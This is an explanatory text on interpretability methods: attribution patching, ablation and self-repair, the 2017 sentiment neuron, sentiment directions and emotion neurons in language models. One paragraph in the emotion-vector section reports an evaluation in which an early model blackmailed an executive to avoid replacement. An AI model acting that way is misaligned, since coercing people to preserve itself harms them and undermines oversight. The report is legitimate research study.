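(alternative activation − original activation) × gradient.

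If a neuron's activation is 3 on the original text and 1 on the alternative, and the gradient is 0.5, the predicted change is (1 − 3) × 0.5 = −1, so replacing the original activation with the alternative one should lower the logit difference by about 1. Han and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their score for this neuron would be +1, which indicates that the neuron contributes to the original answer.

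A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two inputs and also affects the model's output. In one of Han and colleagues' examples, the model must choose "are" after "The keys on the table" and "is" after "The key on the table". Many neurons may respond differently to "keys" and "key", but those that don't affect the choice of verb will have a gradient near zero and so score low.

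The estimate assumes that the effect continues at the same rate from 3 to 1, but the rate often changes. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and measured effects for connections between components and found a weak relationship (R² = 0.27). The estimates were about twice as large as the measured effects.

The method can also miss large effects. An attention weight close to 0 barely responds to a small change in how well a key matches a query, so its gradient is tiny. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and the first position's score is 5 lower than the second's, which gives the first a weight of 0.007. Raising the first position's score by 10 would increase its weight by 0.99, but the gradient predicts an increase of only 0.07. *AtP* (2024) describes this problem and corrects for it by recalculating the attention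 weights before applying the gradient to the rest of the model.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) trace most of the error to how the rest of the network responds. The curvature they measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Their correction adds half the network's curvature times the square of the change in activation. If the curvature for our neuron is 0.2, the correction is ½ × 0.2 × (−2)² = 0.4, and the estimate moves from −1 to −0.6. They decide which components need a closer look by dividing the size of the correction by the size of the first estimate, which gives 0.4 for our neuron. A value near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate. Attribution patching is therefore a good way to choose candidates, which direct patching should confirm.

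### Removing inputs from a probe

Researchers sometimes say they have ablated neurons when they have only removed them from a probe's inputs. Durrani and colleagues ran this kind of test when they compared BERT's top-ranked coordinates with random ones. BERT had already finished running, so the experiment could not change its behaviour and tested only which coordinates the probe relied on.

To test which coordinates a model relies on, researchers have to delete them while the model is running and let its later layers process the result. Antverg and Belinkov did this with multilingual BERT. In most cases, they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero in the second layer, or 200 to 300 in later layers, without changing the words the model predicted, even though they started with the coordinates ranked as carrying the most grammatical information.

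Zeroing 50 of those coordinates in the second layer changed 1 per cent of predictions for Spanish words with a gender, but shifting the same 50 towards the other gender changed 49 per cent, so the model did not ignore them. Antverg and Belinkov used large shifts, however, moving the top-ranked coordinate by eight times the difference between the two genders' averages and lower-ranked ones by smaller multiples. Their result shows that the coordinates can control the prediction, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at normal values.

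### Redundancy

Ablation can also miss a component the model uses. Suppose neurons A and B each add 2 to a total, and the model gives the right answer if the total is more than 1.

| Neurons active | Total | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | Yes |
| A only | 2 | Yes |
| B only | 2 | Yes |
| Neither | 0 | No |

Removing either neuron alone changes nothing, but removing both breaks the behaviour, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who tests one neuron at a time would conclude that the model uses neither. If the answer instead needed a total of more than 3, each neuron would be necessary but not sufficient, and removing either one would break the behaviour.

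A continuous measure would help here, because the total falls from 4 to 2 when either neuron is removed. It wouldn't help if B contributed nothing until A was removed. Testing every pair would detect that kind of backup, but 1,000 neurons make 499,500 pairs, and the backup might involve more than two neurons. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) start with a group of components already known to matter. They measure the effect of removing each remaining component, first with the known group present and then without it, and look for components whose removal has a larger effect when the group is absent.

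On the backup name-copying heads in GPT-2, the method ranked a backup head above another head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that examined only the intact model. Some models may have no compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models used to process whether something is alive, repeated the search, and found almost nothing that could replace them. The search could still have missed a more widely spread backup.

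### Self-repair

In self-repair, later components change their output and so make up for part of what the researcher removed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head that directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. If removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3.

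In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that models can compensate when whole attention layers are ablated. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and could have trained a model to compensate for missing parts. Rushing and Nanda then found the same effect for individual heads on general text. The amount of compensation varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model performed better without a head.

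Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, it rescales the stream to a standard size. Removing a component usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair to this rescaling.

Another part of self-repair comes from components that were counteracting the one the researcher removed. Suppose a head adds 1 to the right answer's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, for a combined contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron stops subtracting, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found that two heads that counteract others in this way accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in GPT-2's name-copying task.

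Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general works like this, without any component switching on in response to damage. They studied four models that judged whether statements were true, and gradually changed the activation of the one or two neurons most responsible for the verdict. The later components' contributions changed along nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on would do nothing until the signal fell below some level. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. The experiment covers one task, and the researchers selected components whose weights clearly favoured words about truth or falsehood, so dormant backups may still exist elsewhere.

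A small effect from ablation is only weak evidence that the model does not use a component, because the rest of the model can compensate for the loss. This self-repair is usually incomplete, though, so ablating the most important components still tends to have a noticeable effect.

### Damage and controls

The opposite mistake is to treat general damage as evidence of a specific role. An intervention can put the model in a state that no text would produce and that its later layers were never trained on, so even the sign of the measured effect can be misleading. Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing a head that had been helping the correct token in the small model Pythia-160M could raise that token's logit, because of LayerNorm rescaling.

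Extreme values and negative scaling carry the greatest risk of misleading results. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) multiplied the activation of a neuron associated with Barack Obama by −3, and the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123. They describe this as a test of necessity. But reversing the sign of the activation makes the neuron subtract the vector it normally adds, so the drop could reflect active interference as well as the loss of the neuron. Mean ablation would be a stricter test.

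In the same experiment, the model's score for facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996, so the intervention had not damaged its recall in general. To test whether activating a neuron was sufficient for recall, Yona and colleagues replaced names with a placeholder and switched on a neuron associated with the missing name. On questions the model could answer when it saw the name, a right answer was among its top five predictions 63.3 per cent of the time. Switching on a neuron for the wrong entity reduced this to 1.8 per cent, so strongly activating just any entity neuron was not enough.

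Random components are another common control. They should match the chosen ones in number, layer and typical activation, since removing 50 very active neurons may do more damage than removing 50 less active ones. In a particularly demanding version, Gong and colleagues generated 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the real set in depth, damage to the task and disturbance to the output. Removing those sets did not reveal the backup heads, and the method's ranking score fell from 0.94 to 0.40, below the 0.5 expected by chance.

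Finally, the researcher should apply the same intervention during unrelated tasks, and the disruption has to be comparable across tasks. Han and colleagues, for example, test one task's neurons on a second task by replacing their activations with those from an altered version of the second task, such as a sum with one number changed. An intervention that disrupts sentiment but not arithmetic has a more specific effect than one that disrupts both. If intervening on other components has the reverse effect, the result is a double dissociation, which is stronger evidence that the two functions are separate.

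## The sentiment neuron of 2017

In April 2017, three researchers at OpenAI reported that one unit of a language model tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, although the model was trained without sentiment labels. The unit became known as the sentiment neuron. Two years later, two researchers at the Toronto company Kira Systems showed that a classifier could detect sentiment about as well without it.

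### The network

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) used a recurrent network, which reads a text one step at a time and carries a fixed number of values from each step to the next. The network was a multiplicative LSTM, a variant of the long short-term memory network, with a single layer of 4,096 units. It read text as bytes, which in English are mostly single letters, and predicted the next byte. They trained it on 82 million Amazon product reviews, or about 38 billion bytes, and one pass through them took about a month on four graphics processors.

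Each unit of an LSTM has a memory value c, which changes at every step:

new c = f × old c + i × v

Here v is a candidate for the new value. The gates f and i are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old value to keep and how much of the candidate to add. Suppose c is 0.8 after the word "wonderful". If f stays at 1 and i at 0 over the neutral text that follows, c remains 0.8. If, at the word "dreadful", f is 0.5, i is 1 and v is −0.9, c becomes 0.5 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.9) = −0.5. A unit can therefore hold a running estimate of sentiment over many steps. The gates and candidates of every unit depend on the current byte and on the previous outputs of all the units, so information in one unit can spread to the others.

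### How the researchers found the unit

To find out what the network had learned, Radford and colleagues ran labelled reviews through it and recorded the 4,096 memory values after the last byte, rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. They trained a linear classifier on these values with an L1 penalty, which pushes most weights to zero. The classifier reached 91.8 per cent accuracy on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a collection of sentences from film reviews. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had reached 90.2 per cent.

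According to OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), the classifier also needed only 11 labelled examples to match one earlier network and 232 to match the previous best. Those systems had trained on 6,920. The researchers noticed that the classifier was using surprisingly few units, and found that one of them predicted sentiment very well.

The unit's final values on IMDB film reviews formed two separate clusters, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this unit alone classified 92.30 per cent of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88 per cent for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues inferred from this small gap that the unit held almost all of the information the model retained about sentiment.

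The unit responded to more than individual words. In OpenAI's example, "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", its value fell after "lost" and fell further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" expresses no sentiment. *Sentiment Neuron*, a blog post by Rakesh Chada (2017) that examined the released network, also found large changes at the ends of sentences. Using a threshold of zero, which requires no labels to set, Chada classified about 93.7 per cent of Yelp business reviews correctly. The misclassified reviews included one that opened sarcastically and one that ended by praising a different restaurant.

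Away from reviews, the model lost its advantage. Radford and colleagues tested classifiers that used all the units on four smaller datasets:

| Dataset | What the classifier must decide | Accuracy of the 2017 model | Best earlier method listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | Sentiment of film reviews | 86.9% | 83.1% |
| CR | Sentiment of product reviews | 91.4% | 86.3% |
| SUBJ | Whether a text is subjective or objective | 94.6% | 95.5% |
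| MPQA | Whether an opinion is positive or negative | 88.5% | 93.3% |

The MPQA result matters most for the claim about sentiment because the task still involves telling positive from negative. The model did worse on it than several earlier methods, so part of what it had learned was probably specific to reviews.

### Setting the unit by hand

Radford and colleagues also held the unit at 1 or −1 at every step while the network generated text. The samples included "Best hammock ever!" with the unit at 1 and "A waste of time and money." with it at −1. This early example of steering showed that the unit could influence the output as well as track the input.

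The evidence was a small set of samples, with no count of how often the sentiment matched the setting and no unaltered samples for comparison. Some of the negative samples were mixed. One began with "Great little item", followed by a complaint that the product was hard to attach to a crib. Chada also found mismatches, but in one striking success, with the unit set to positive, the network continued "I can't" with "wait to try the other flavors".

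Chada then held a different unit, 801, at −1, and the network generated "This is the greatest movie ever!" This is only one sample, but it raises the possibility that units other than the sentiment neuron could also affect the tone of the text.

### Classifying without the unit

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) tested how much the classifier depended on the sentiment unit. Using the network OpenAI had released, they trained one classifier on all the units, one on all but the sentiment unit, and one on the sentiment unit alone.

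| Units the classifier used | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment unit | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment unit only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Leaving out the unit never lowered accuracy by more than 0.7 percentage points. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, which Donnelly and Roegiest take as a sign that the unit was interfering with classification. But a difference of about one sentence in 900 is too small to support that conclusion. Using only the sentiment unit lowered accuracy by about three points on each of the three datasets of short texts. On SST, this raised the error rate from 8.2 to 11.5 per cent.

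The IMDB results show a flaw in the original inference from Radford and colleagues' finding that the other units added little to what the sentiment unit provided. Without the sentiment unit, the other 4,095 units scored 91.77 per cent, slightly more than it scored alone. This suggests that they added little because they contained much the same information about sentiment, rather than because they contained little of it.

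Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on random sets of 100 units. Most of them beat the sentiment unit, whose accuracy fell in the lower tail of their distribution. Only about 24 of the 1,000 sets would be expected to include the sentiment unit, so its presence can't explain why most of the classifiers did better.

This comparison can make the sentiment unit look less informative than it is, because many weak signals can add up to a strong one. If 101 units each predicted sentiment correctly 60 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real units share many of their errors, so the gain would be smaller. The random sets show that information about sentiment was widespread, but not that a typical unit was nearly as informative as the sentiment unit. Donnelly and Roegiest found a few other units that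 came close to it on their own, and many that predicted sentiment poorly.

When they retrained the network from scratch, a strong sentiment unit appeared again, but with positive and negative reversed. They report the same reversal in a reproduction by NVIDIA. The unit was therefore not an accident of one training run, though its sign was arbitrary. *Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes how the NVIDIA researchers cut the training time from a month to four hours, with similar accuracy on SST and IMDB.

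### What the last word did

Donnelly and Roegiest then added one word to the end of every test text. Adding "Wonderful" cut accuracy on SST from 91.76 to 52.17 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, and adding "Terrible" cut it to 72.16 per cent. IMDB reviews are about ten times as long. Adding "Wonderful" to them lowered accuracy by only about one point, but adding ten positive words lowered it to 50.30 per cent.

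The classifier in this test used all the units, so the weakness was not limited to the sentiment unit. The network's state after the last byte reflected recent sentiment much more than that of the whole text. Radford and colleagues had already described the unit as an estimate of local sentiment, and suspected that the model focused on the last few sentences of long documents.

Averaging each unit's value over the whole text made the classifier far more robust. Its accuracy on SST was 88.03 per cent on the original texts and 89.13 per cent with "Wonderful" added. The classifier also gave large weights to more units when it used the averaged values. The sentiment unit's dominance therefore depended partly on reading the network's state at the end of the text.

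### Whether the network relied on the unit

Donnelly and Roegiest removed the sentiment unit from the classifier's inputs but left it in the running network, so their results can't show whether the network used it to predict the next byte. Each unit's output affects the others at the next step, so some of the information about sentiment in the other 4,095 units may have come from the sentiment unit.

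The generated reviews don't settle the question either, because the network might still write clearly positive and negative reviews if the unit were fixed at its average. Neither paper reports a direct test, which would be to hold the unit there while the network reads reviews, then measure how much worse the network predicts the next byte and how well the other units still predict sentiment.

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) ran this kind of experiment on grammar in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. Their LSTM, trained on Wikipedia, had 1,300 units in two layers. They set each unit to zero in turn and checked whether the network still gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in sentences such as "the boys near the car greet the guy", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Zeroing unit 776 reduced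 accuracy on these sentences from 92.0 to 48.0 per cent. When the subject was singular and the noun in between was plural, zeroing unit 988 reduced accuracy from 87.2 to 54.2 per cent.

A classifier could still read the subject's number from the remaining units for several words. But those units switched to the number of the next noun, so they didn't help at the verb. On easy sentences, such as "the boy greets the guy", removing any single unit did little harm. Whether a unit is necessary can therefore depend on the context, even when other units contain some of the same information. The sentiment neuron might have carried sentiment across long neutral passages in a similar way, but without an ablation this is speculation.

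Some evidence also suggests that a unit can be selective without being important. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that in image classifiers, removing components that responded strongly to one class of image did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) discuss the sentiment neuron among other single-unit studies and warn against assuming without a test that an interpretable unit is responsible for a distinct part of a network's behaviour.

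### Why one unit may have emerged

Radford and colleagues called this an open question. They suggested, among other possibilities, that sentiment is especially useful for predicting the text of reviews. A network that detects a reviewer's disappointment can assign a higher probability to "waste of money" than to "highly recommended". The researchers thought it unrealistic to expect a model trained on books to represent the sentiment of reviews as precisely.

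Their other main suggestion was that the network's gates favour storing sentiment in a single unit. Each unit has its own gates, so if one unit stores sentiment, only that unit's gates have to keep or update the value at the right moments. If the same value were spread across 50 units, the gates of all 50 would have to work together.

But gates alone don't guarantee this. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, trained several kinds of recurrent network, including LSTMs, on reviews with sentiment labels. As an LSTM read a review, positive words moved its state one way along a line, negative words moved it the other way, and neutral words barely moved it. Two or three directions accounted for about 90 per cent of the variation in the state. The individual units looked hard to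 interpret, so a network can keep a running total of sentiment along one direction without a single unit dedicated to it.

Ferreira and Whitehead (2019), in *Learning to Generate Music With Sentiment*, trained the same 4,096-unit design on piano arrangements of video-game music. Their L1-penalised classifier used 161 units to predict whether a phrase was positive or negative. This suggests that the single sentiment unit found in 2017 depended on the data as well as the design. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the music network learned from only 728 pieces and altered copies of them, and the mood of a tune may be harder to identify than the sentiment of a review.

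Reading text byte by byte could also have encouraged a long-lasting memory, because a review of 175 words takes roughly 1,000 steps. But the network that Lakretz and colleagues studied read whole words from an encyclopedia and still developed single units for grammatical number. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports a similar concentration in 20 Italian networks. Removing three of each network's 1,300 units reduced average accuracy on difficult cases of gender agreement to near chance. A few units can therefore become specialised without byte-level input or a narrow subject. For sentiment, I think the narrow data is the most likely reason, helped by the gates.

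### How far the case carries over to transformers

The sentiment neuron has no exact counterpart in a transformer. It kept its value from one byte to the next, whereas a transformer computes each MLP neuron's activation anew at every token position. A coordinate of the residual stream persists from layer to layer rather than along the text, and it has no gates of its own. A running total is also less necessary in a transformer, because attention heads can copy information directly from earlier positions.

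Transformers can still learn about sentiment from the same Amazon reviews. In *Practical Text Classification With Large Pre-Trained Language Models*, Kant, Puri and colleagues (2018) trained a transformer and a multiplicative LSTM on the reviews, then trained both further on labelled examples. The transformer scored 90.9 per cent on SST and the LSTM 90.4 per cent. The two networks may store sentiment differently despite their similar accuracy. Later work on transformers, such as *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, describes sentiment as a direction that mixes many coordinates rather than as a single unit.

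Single neurons can nevertheless have large effects in transformers. Arora and colleagues studied a neuron that helps a model name the capital of the state that contains a given city, such as Austin for Dallas. They multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2 and, in most of their examples, could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state. This neuron contributes to one step in answering a factual question, whereas the sentiment neuron tracked sentiment through an entire review.

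## Sentiment and emotion in transformer models

In 2023, Tigges and colleagues reported that sentiment in two families of transformers, GPT-2 and Pythia, lies mostly along one direction in the residual stream. Other researchers have since looked for neurons and attention heads that specialise in particular emotions, such as anger or disgust. Their results are less consistent, partly because different search methods pick out different neurons.

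### Finding the direction

Tigges and colleagues used short reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is", with either positive or negative words in the two slots. They recorded the residual stream at the adjective. The simplest of their five methods takes the average state for positive reviews and subtracts the average for negative ones:

d = (1/|P|) Σ a_p − (1/|N|) Σ a_n

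P is the set of positive reviews, |P| is how many there are, and a_p is the residual stream at the adjective in review p. N, |N| and a_n are defined the same way for negative reviews. If the positive states average (2, 1) and the negative states (−3, −1), their difference d is (5, 2).

Of the other four methods, one used the weights of a linear probe as the direction. Another split the states into two clusters and took the line between their centres. A third, principal component analysis, found the line along which the states vary most. The last trained a direction so that patching along it changed the model's answer as much as possible.

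The five directions were similar to one another, and each was spread over many coordinates of the stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In the first layer of GPT-2 small, it ranged from 0.73 to 0.99 between directions found by different methods, and was at most 0.03 between any of them and a random direction. However, all five methods used the same kind of adjectives, so the directions could also reflect quirks of those words.

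Tests on ordinary web text suggest that the direction tracks more than a list of adjectives. The researchers took the tokens with the most extreme values along it and asked GPT-4 to label their sentiment. The labels matched the direction for 78 to 89 per cent of these tokens, depending on the method. The large middle of the range was mostly neutral words.

The sentiment direction also responds to negation. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" is negative in GPT-2 small's early layers and positive in later ones. Across 27 such examples, between 78 and 100 per cent of values changed in this way. Individual neurons seem to contribute. One in layer 3 activates on "hesitate" after a negation, and the vector it adds to the residual stream is unusually well aligned with the sentiment direction. An attention head in layer 1 probably helps, because it attends from "hesitate" to a preceding "not"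 but not to a preceding "always".

Patching showed that the direction affects the output, but much less on natural reviews than on the artificial ones. The table gives results for Pythia-1.4B, using the best layer for each method. The natural reviews were phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) that the model had classified correctly.

| Direction | Shift in logit difference, artificial reviews | Shift, SST | Answers flipped, SST |
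|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 73.9% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| Clustering | 67.2% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| Principal component | 62.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Trained to change the answer | 109.8% | 47.0% | 53.5% |

The trained direction did best by a wide margin, but training can find mechanisms that the model does not normally use. On SST, the share of flipped answers fell to 49.0 per cent when this method used two dimensions instead of one, and to 39.4 per cent with three. The extra dimensions probably captured details of the artificial reviews.

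### The nine-head circuit

Tigges and colleagues then traced how GPT-2 small determines the sentiment of an artificial review. They found nine attention heads that work in three steps. In the usual notation, head 7.1 is head 1 of layer 7.

1. Heads 6.4, 7.1 and 7.5 attend from the second "movie" to the adjective and verb, and write information about their sentiment into the stream at "movie".
2. At the last token, "is", heads 10.1, 10.4 and 11.9 read the adjective and verb directly. Heads 8.5 and 9.10 read the stored information at "movie", and head 9.2 reads from both places.
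3. These six heads add their outputs to the stream at "is", which raises the logits of words such as "great" or "terrible".

The word "movie" has no sentiment of its own, so the model is storing sentiment information at that word's position. The stored information makes a modest difference in this short prompt. Patching the outputs of heads 7.1 and 7.5, as they reach the heads that read from "movie", shifted the logit difference by 7 and 4 per cent respectively.

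To see how much of the circuit depends on the sentiment direction, the researchers patched the circuit at the adjective and verb, first along that direction alone and then along all directions.

| Patch | Predictions flipped | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction only | 58.3% | 54.8% |
| All directions | 97% | 75% |

The sentiment direction accounts for about three-quarters of the full patch's effect on the logit difference. The rest must come from other information at those two words, possibly including which adjective was used. The researchers concentrated on attention heads, so the circuit largely leaves out any contribution from the MLPs.

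### Sentiment stored at commas and names

Storage matters more in longer texts. Tigges and colleagues gave Pythia-2.8B stories in which Carl hates parties, Jack loves them, and both receive an invitation to a gala. The story ends "Jack feels very", and the model has to keep track of who likes what to correctly give "excited" a higher probability than "nervous".

The most important heads attended mainly to the comma after "Jack loves parties". They copied information from there to the second "Jack" and to "feels", where later heads used it. The comma and the name are neutral, but the hidden states at those positions encoded Jack's attitude to parties.

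The researchers tested this by replacing the values the heads read at chosen positions with those from a story in which the two preferences were reversed. They held the attention weights fixed so that attention could not shift to other positions. Replacing the values at the commas alone reduced the logit difference by 37 per cent, replacing those at the words before the commas reduced it by 38 per cent, and replacing both reduced it by 75 per cent. The model was relying on the commas about as much as on the words that expressed the preferences.

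This reliance increased with distance. In a version with full stops instead of commas, the researchers inserted irrelevant sentences, such as a description of someone's hat, after each preference. They measured the reliance by dividing the effect of patching the full stops by the effect of patching the phrases before them.

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
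|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With 22 extra tokens, the full stops mattered 15 per cent more than the phrases. But 22 tokens is still a short gap, and the experiment doesn't show whether the trend continues over whole pages.

The same thing happens in natural reviews. The researchers selected SST reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

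| Ablation | Accuracy | Share of margin lost | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment direction, all tokens | 62% | 38 ÷ 50 = 76% | 71% |
| Sentiment direction, commas only | 82% | 18 ÷ 50 = 36% | 18% |
| Whole state at commas, set to its average | 81% | 19 ÷ 50 = 38% | 17% |

Ablating random directions at every token changed the results by less than 1 per cent, so general damage cannot explain the losses. Replacing the entire state at the commas hurt performance only slightly more than removing the sentiment direction there, so nearly all the information the model used from the commas for this task seems to lie along that direction.

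The share of the direction's effect that passes through commas depends on the measure. Commas account for 18 of the 38 points of accuracy lost (47 per cent), which is the basis for the researchers' statement that nearly half of the effect passes through them. They account for 18 of the 71 points lost in logit difference (25 per cent). A small change can flip the answer on reviews that the model only just got right, so 25 per cent is probably the safer estimate.

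### Whether "positive versus negative" is one feature

A single direction can summarise several different properties. Tigges and colleagues suspected that their sentiment direction would split into more specific kinds of sentiment. They also considered whether the model has one direction with two ends, or separate directions for positive and negative. These descriptions can be equivalent. If x is a direction for emotionally charged words of either kind and y is the sentiment direction, then x + y points towards positive words and x − y towards negative ones. But y alone may not distinguish a neutral word from a mixed one such as "bittersweet", because both could have a value near zero on it.

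In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied this in more detail in a deployed model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the residual stream over the stories for each emotion, then subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. This gave them one vector for each emotion.

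These vectors differed mainly in how pleasant the emotion was, and this difference matched human ratings well (a correlation of 0.81) but accounted for only 26 per cent of the variation. The next largest difference, which roughly separated calm emotions from intense ones, accounted for 15 per cent. Anger and sadness, for example, are both negative but differ in intensity. The percentages depend on the 171 words the researchers chose, and a list with fewer subtle distinctions would probably give pleasantness a larger share. Even so, a sentiment direction that separates "incredible" from "horrible" leaves out much of what the model represents about emotion.

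Claude Sonnet 4.5 also seems to store emotional information at punctuation. Every reply follows the word "Assistant" and a colon. The emotion vectors' values at that colon correlated with the reply's emotional tone at 0.87, compared with 0.59 for their values at the punctuation ending the user's message.

Sofroniew and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual people. They wrote 16 texts about two people with different emotions. When a text mentioned one of them again, even by a pronoun such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in later layers. The model could therefore retrieve the emotion when relevant, without keeping it active throughout.

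The researchers also looked for a constant representation of a character's emotion. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters showed, hid or didn't mention their feelings. It identified the right emotion out of 15 in 39 to 83 per cent of held-out cases, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But on ordinary documents, the passages that activated it most had little emotional content, so the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues.

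Steering with the emotion vectors changed the model's choices as well as the tone of its writing. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by an average of 212 points, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. In a test scenario where an AI assistant could avoid replacement by blackmailing an executive, an early version of the model blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Adding the "desperate" vector made blackmail more common, and subtracting it made blackmail less common. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect.

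The subtraction results suggest that the model was relying on some of this information at its normal strength, though ablation would be a stricter test. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies the model feels anything.

### Neurons for individual emotions

A direction can describe what a model represents without showing which components produce it. In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) searched two versions of Llama 3.1 for MLP neurons that respond to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness or surprise. They used about 294,000 artificial dialogues, each written to express one emotion.

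For each neuron, they measured how often it fired on each emotion and converted the six rates into shares q that add up to 1. They then calculated the entropy,

H = −Σ q ln q,

which is low when most of a neuron's firing is on one emotion. They selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy.

In the 8-billion-parameter version, masking the disgust neurons cut accuracy on disgusted dialogues from 96.11 to 37.22 per cent. But masking the happiness neurons barely changed accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70-billion-parameter version, masking the disgust neurons barely changed accuracy on disgust, while masking the surprise neurons lowered accuracy on surprise from 93.17 to 73.83 per cent.

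The groups also overlapped, by 48 per cent for disgust and anger in the smaller model. Lee and colleagues suggest that when masking has no effect, other neurons make up for the loss. That may be true, but masking would also have no effect if the selected neurons had never mattered.

A second experiment on the same 8-billion-parameter model adds to the doubt. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, also selected neurons by entropy but used everyday conversations. Zeroing the selected neurons raised accuracy for five of the six emotions, by 1 to 8 points. Accuracy for disgust rose by 3.5 points, whereas it had fallen by 59 points in the earlier experiment.

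The selection rule may be part of the problem. Entropy depends on how a neuron's firing is distributed, and ignores how often it fires. Three imaginary neurons show what this means for anger:

| Neuron | Fires on anger | Fires on each of three other emotions | Entropy | Difference from average | Margin over runner-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 20% | 1.33 | 15 points | 20 points |
| B | 95% | 94% | 1.39 | 0.75 points | 1 point |
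| C | 0.2% | 0% | 0 | 0.15 points | 0.2 points |

Ranking neurons by how often they fire on anger would put B first, but B fires on almost everything. Ranking by lowest entropy would put C first, though it is nearly always silent. The last two columns measure how far a neuron's rate for anger is from its average rate across all four emotions, and how far it is above the next-highest rate. A ranks first on both because it fires often and responds noticeably more to anger.

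In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) compared these four rules on three models that take speech as input. They asked each model to choose the speaker's emotion from a list. For each rule and emotion, they masked the top 0.5 per cent of neurons. The first number in each table cell is the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the emotion whose neurons they masked. The second is the average change on the other emotions.

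| Selection rule | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firing rate | −7.6 / −7.3 | 0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Entropy | 1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Difference from average | −13.1 / 0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin over runner-up | −13.5 / 1.8 | −11.7 / 0.4 | −14.6 / 0.7 |

Masking random sets of neurons of the same size changed accuracy by about half a point or less. In Audio Flamingo 3, masking the neurons selected by firing rate sharply reduced accuracy across emotions, not just on the target emotion. Masking those selected by entropy mostly had little effect. With the other two selection rules, masking lowered accuracy on the target emotion by 12 to 15 points and, on average, barely affected the others. Masking more neurons lowered accuracy further on the target emotion, but also on the others. Amplifying the neurons instead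 raised accuracy on the target emotion by 2 to 3 points.

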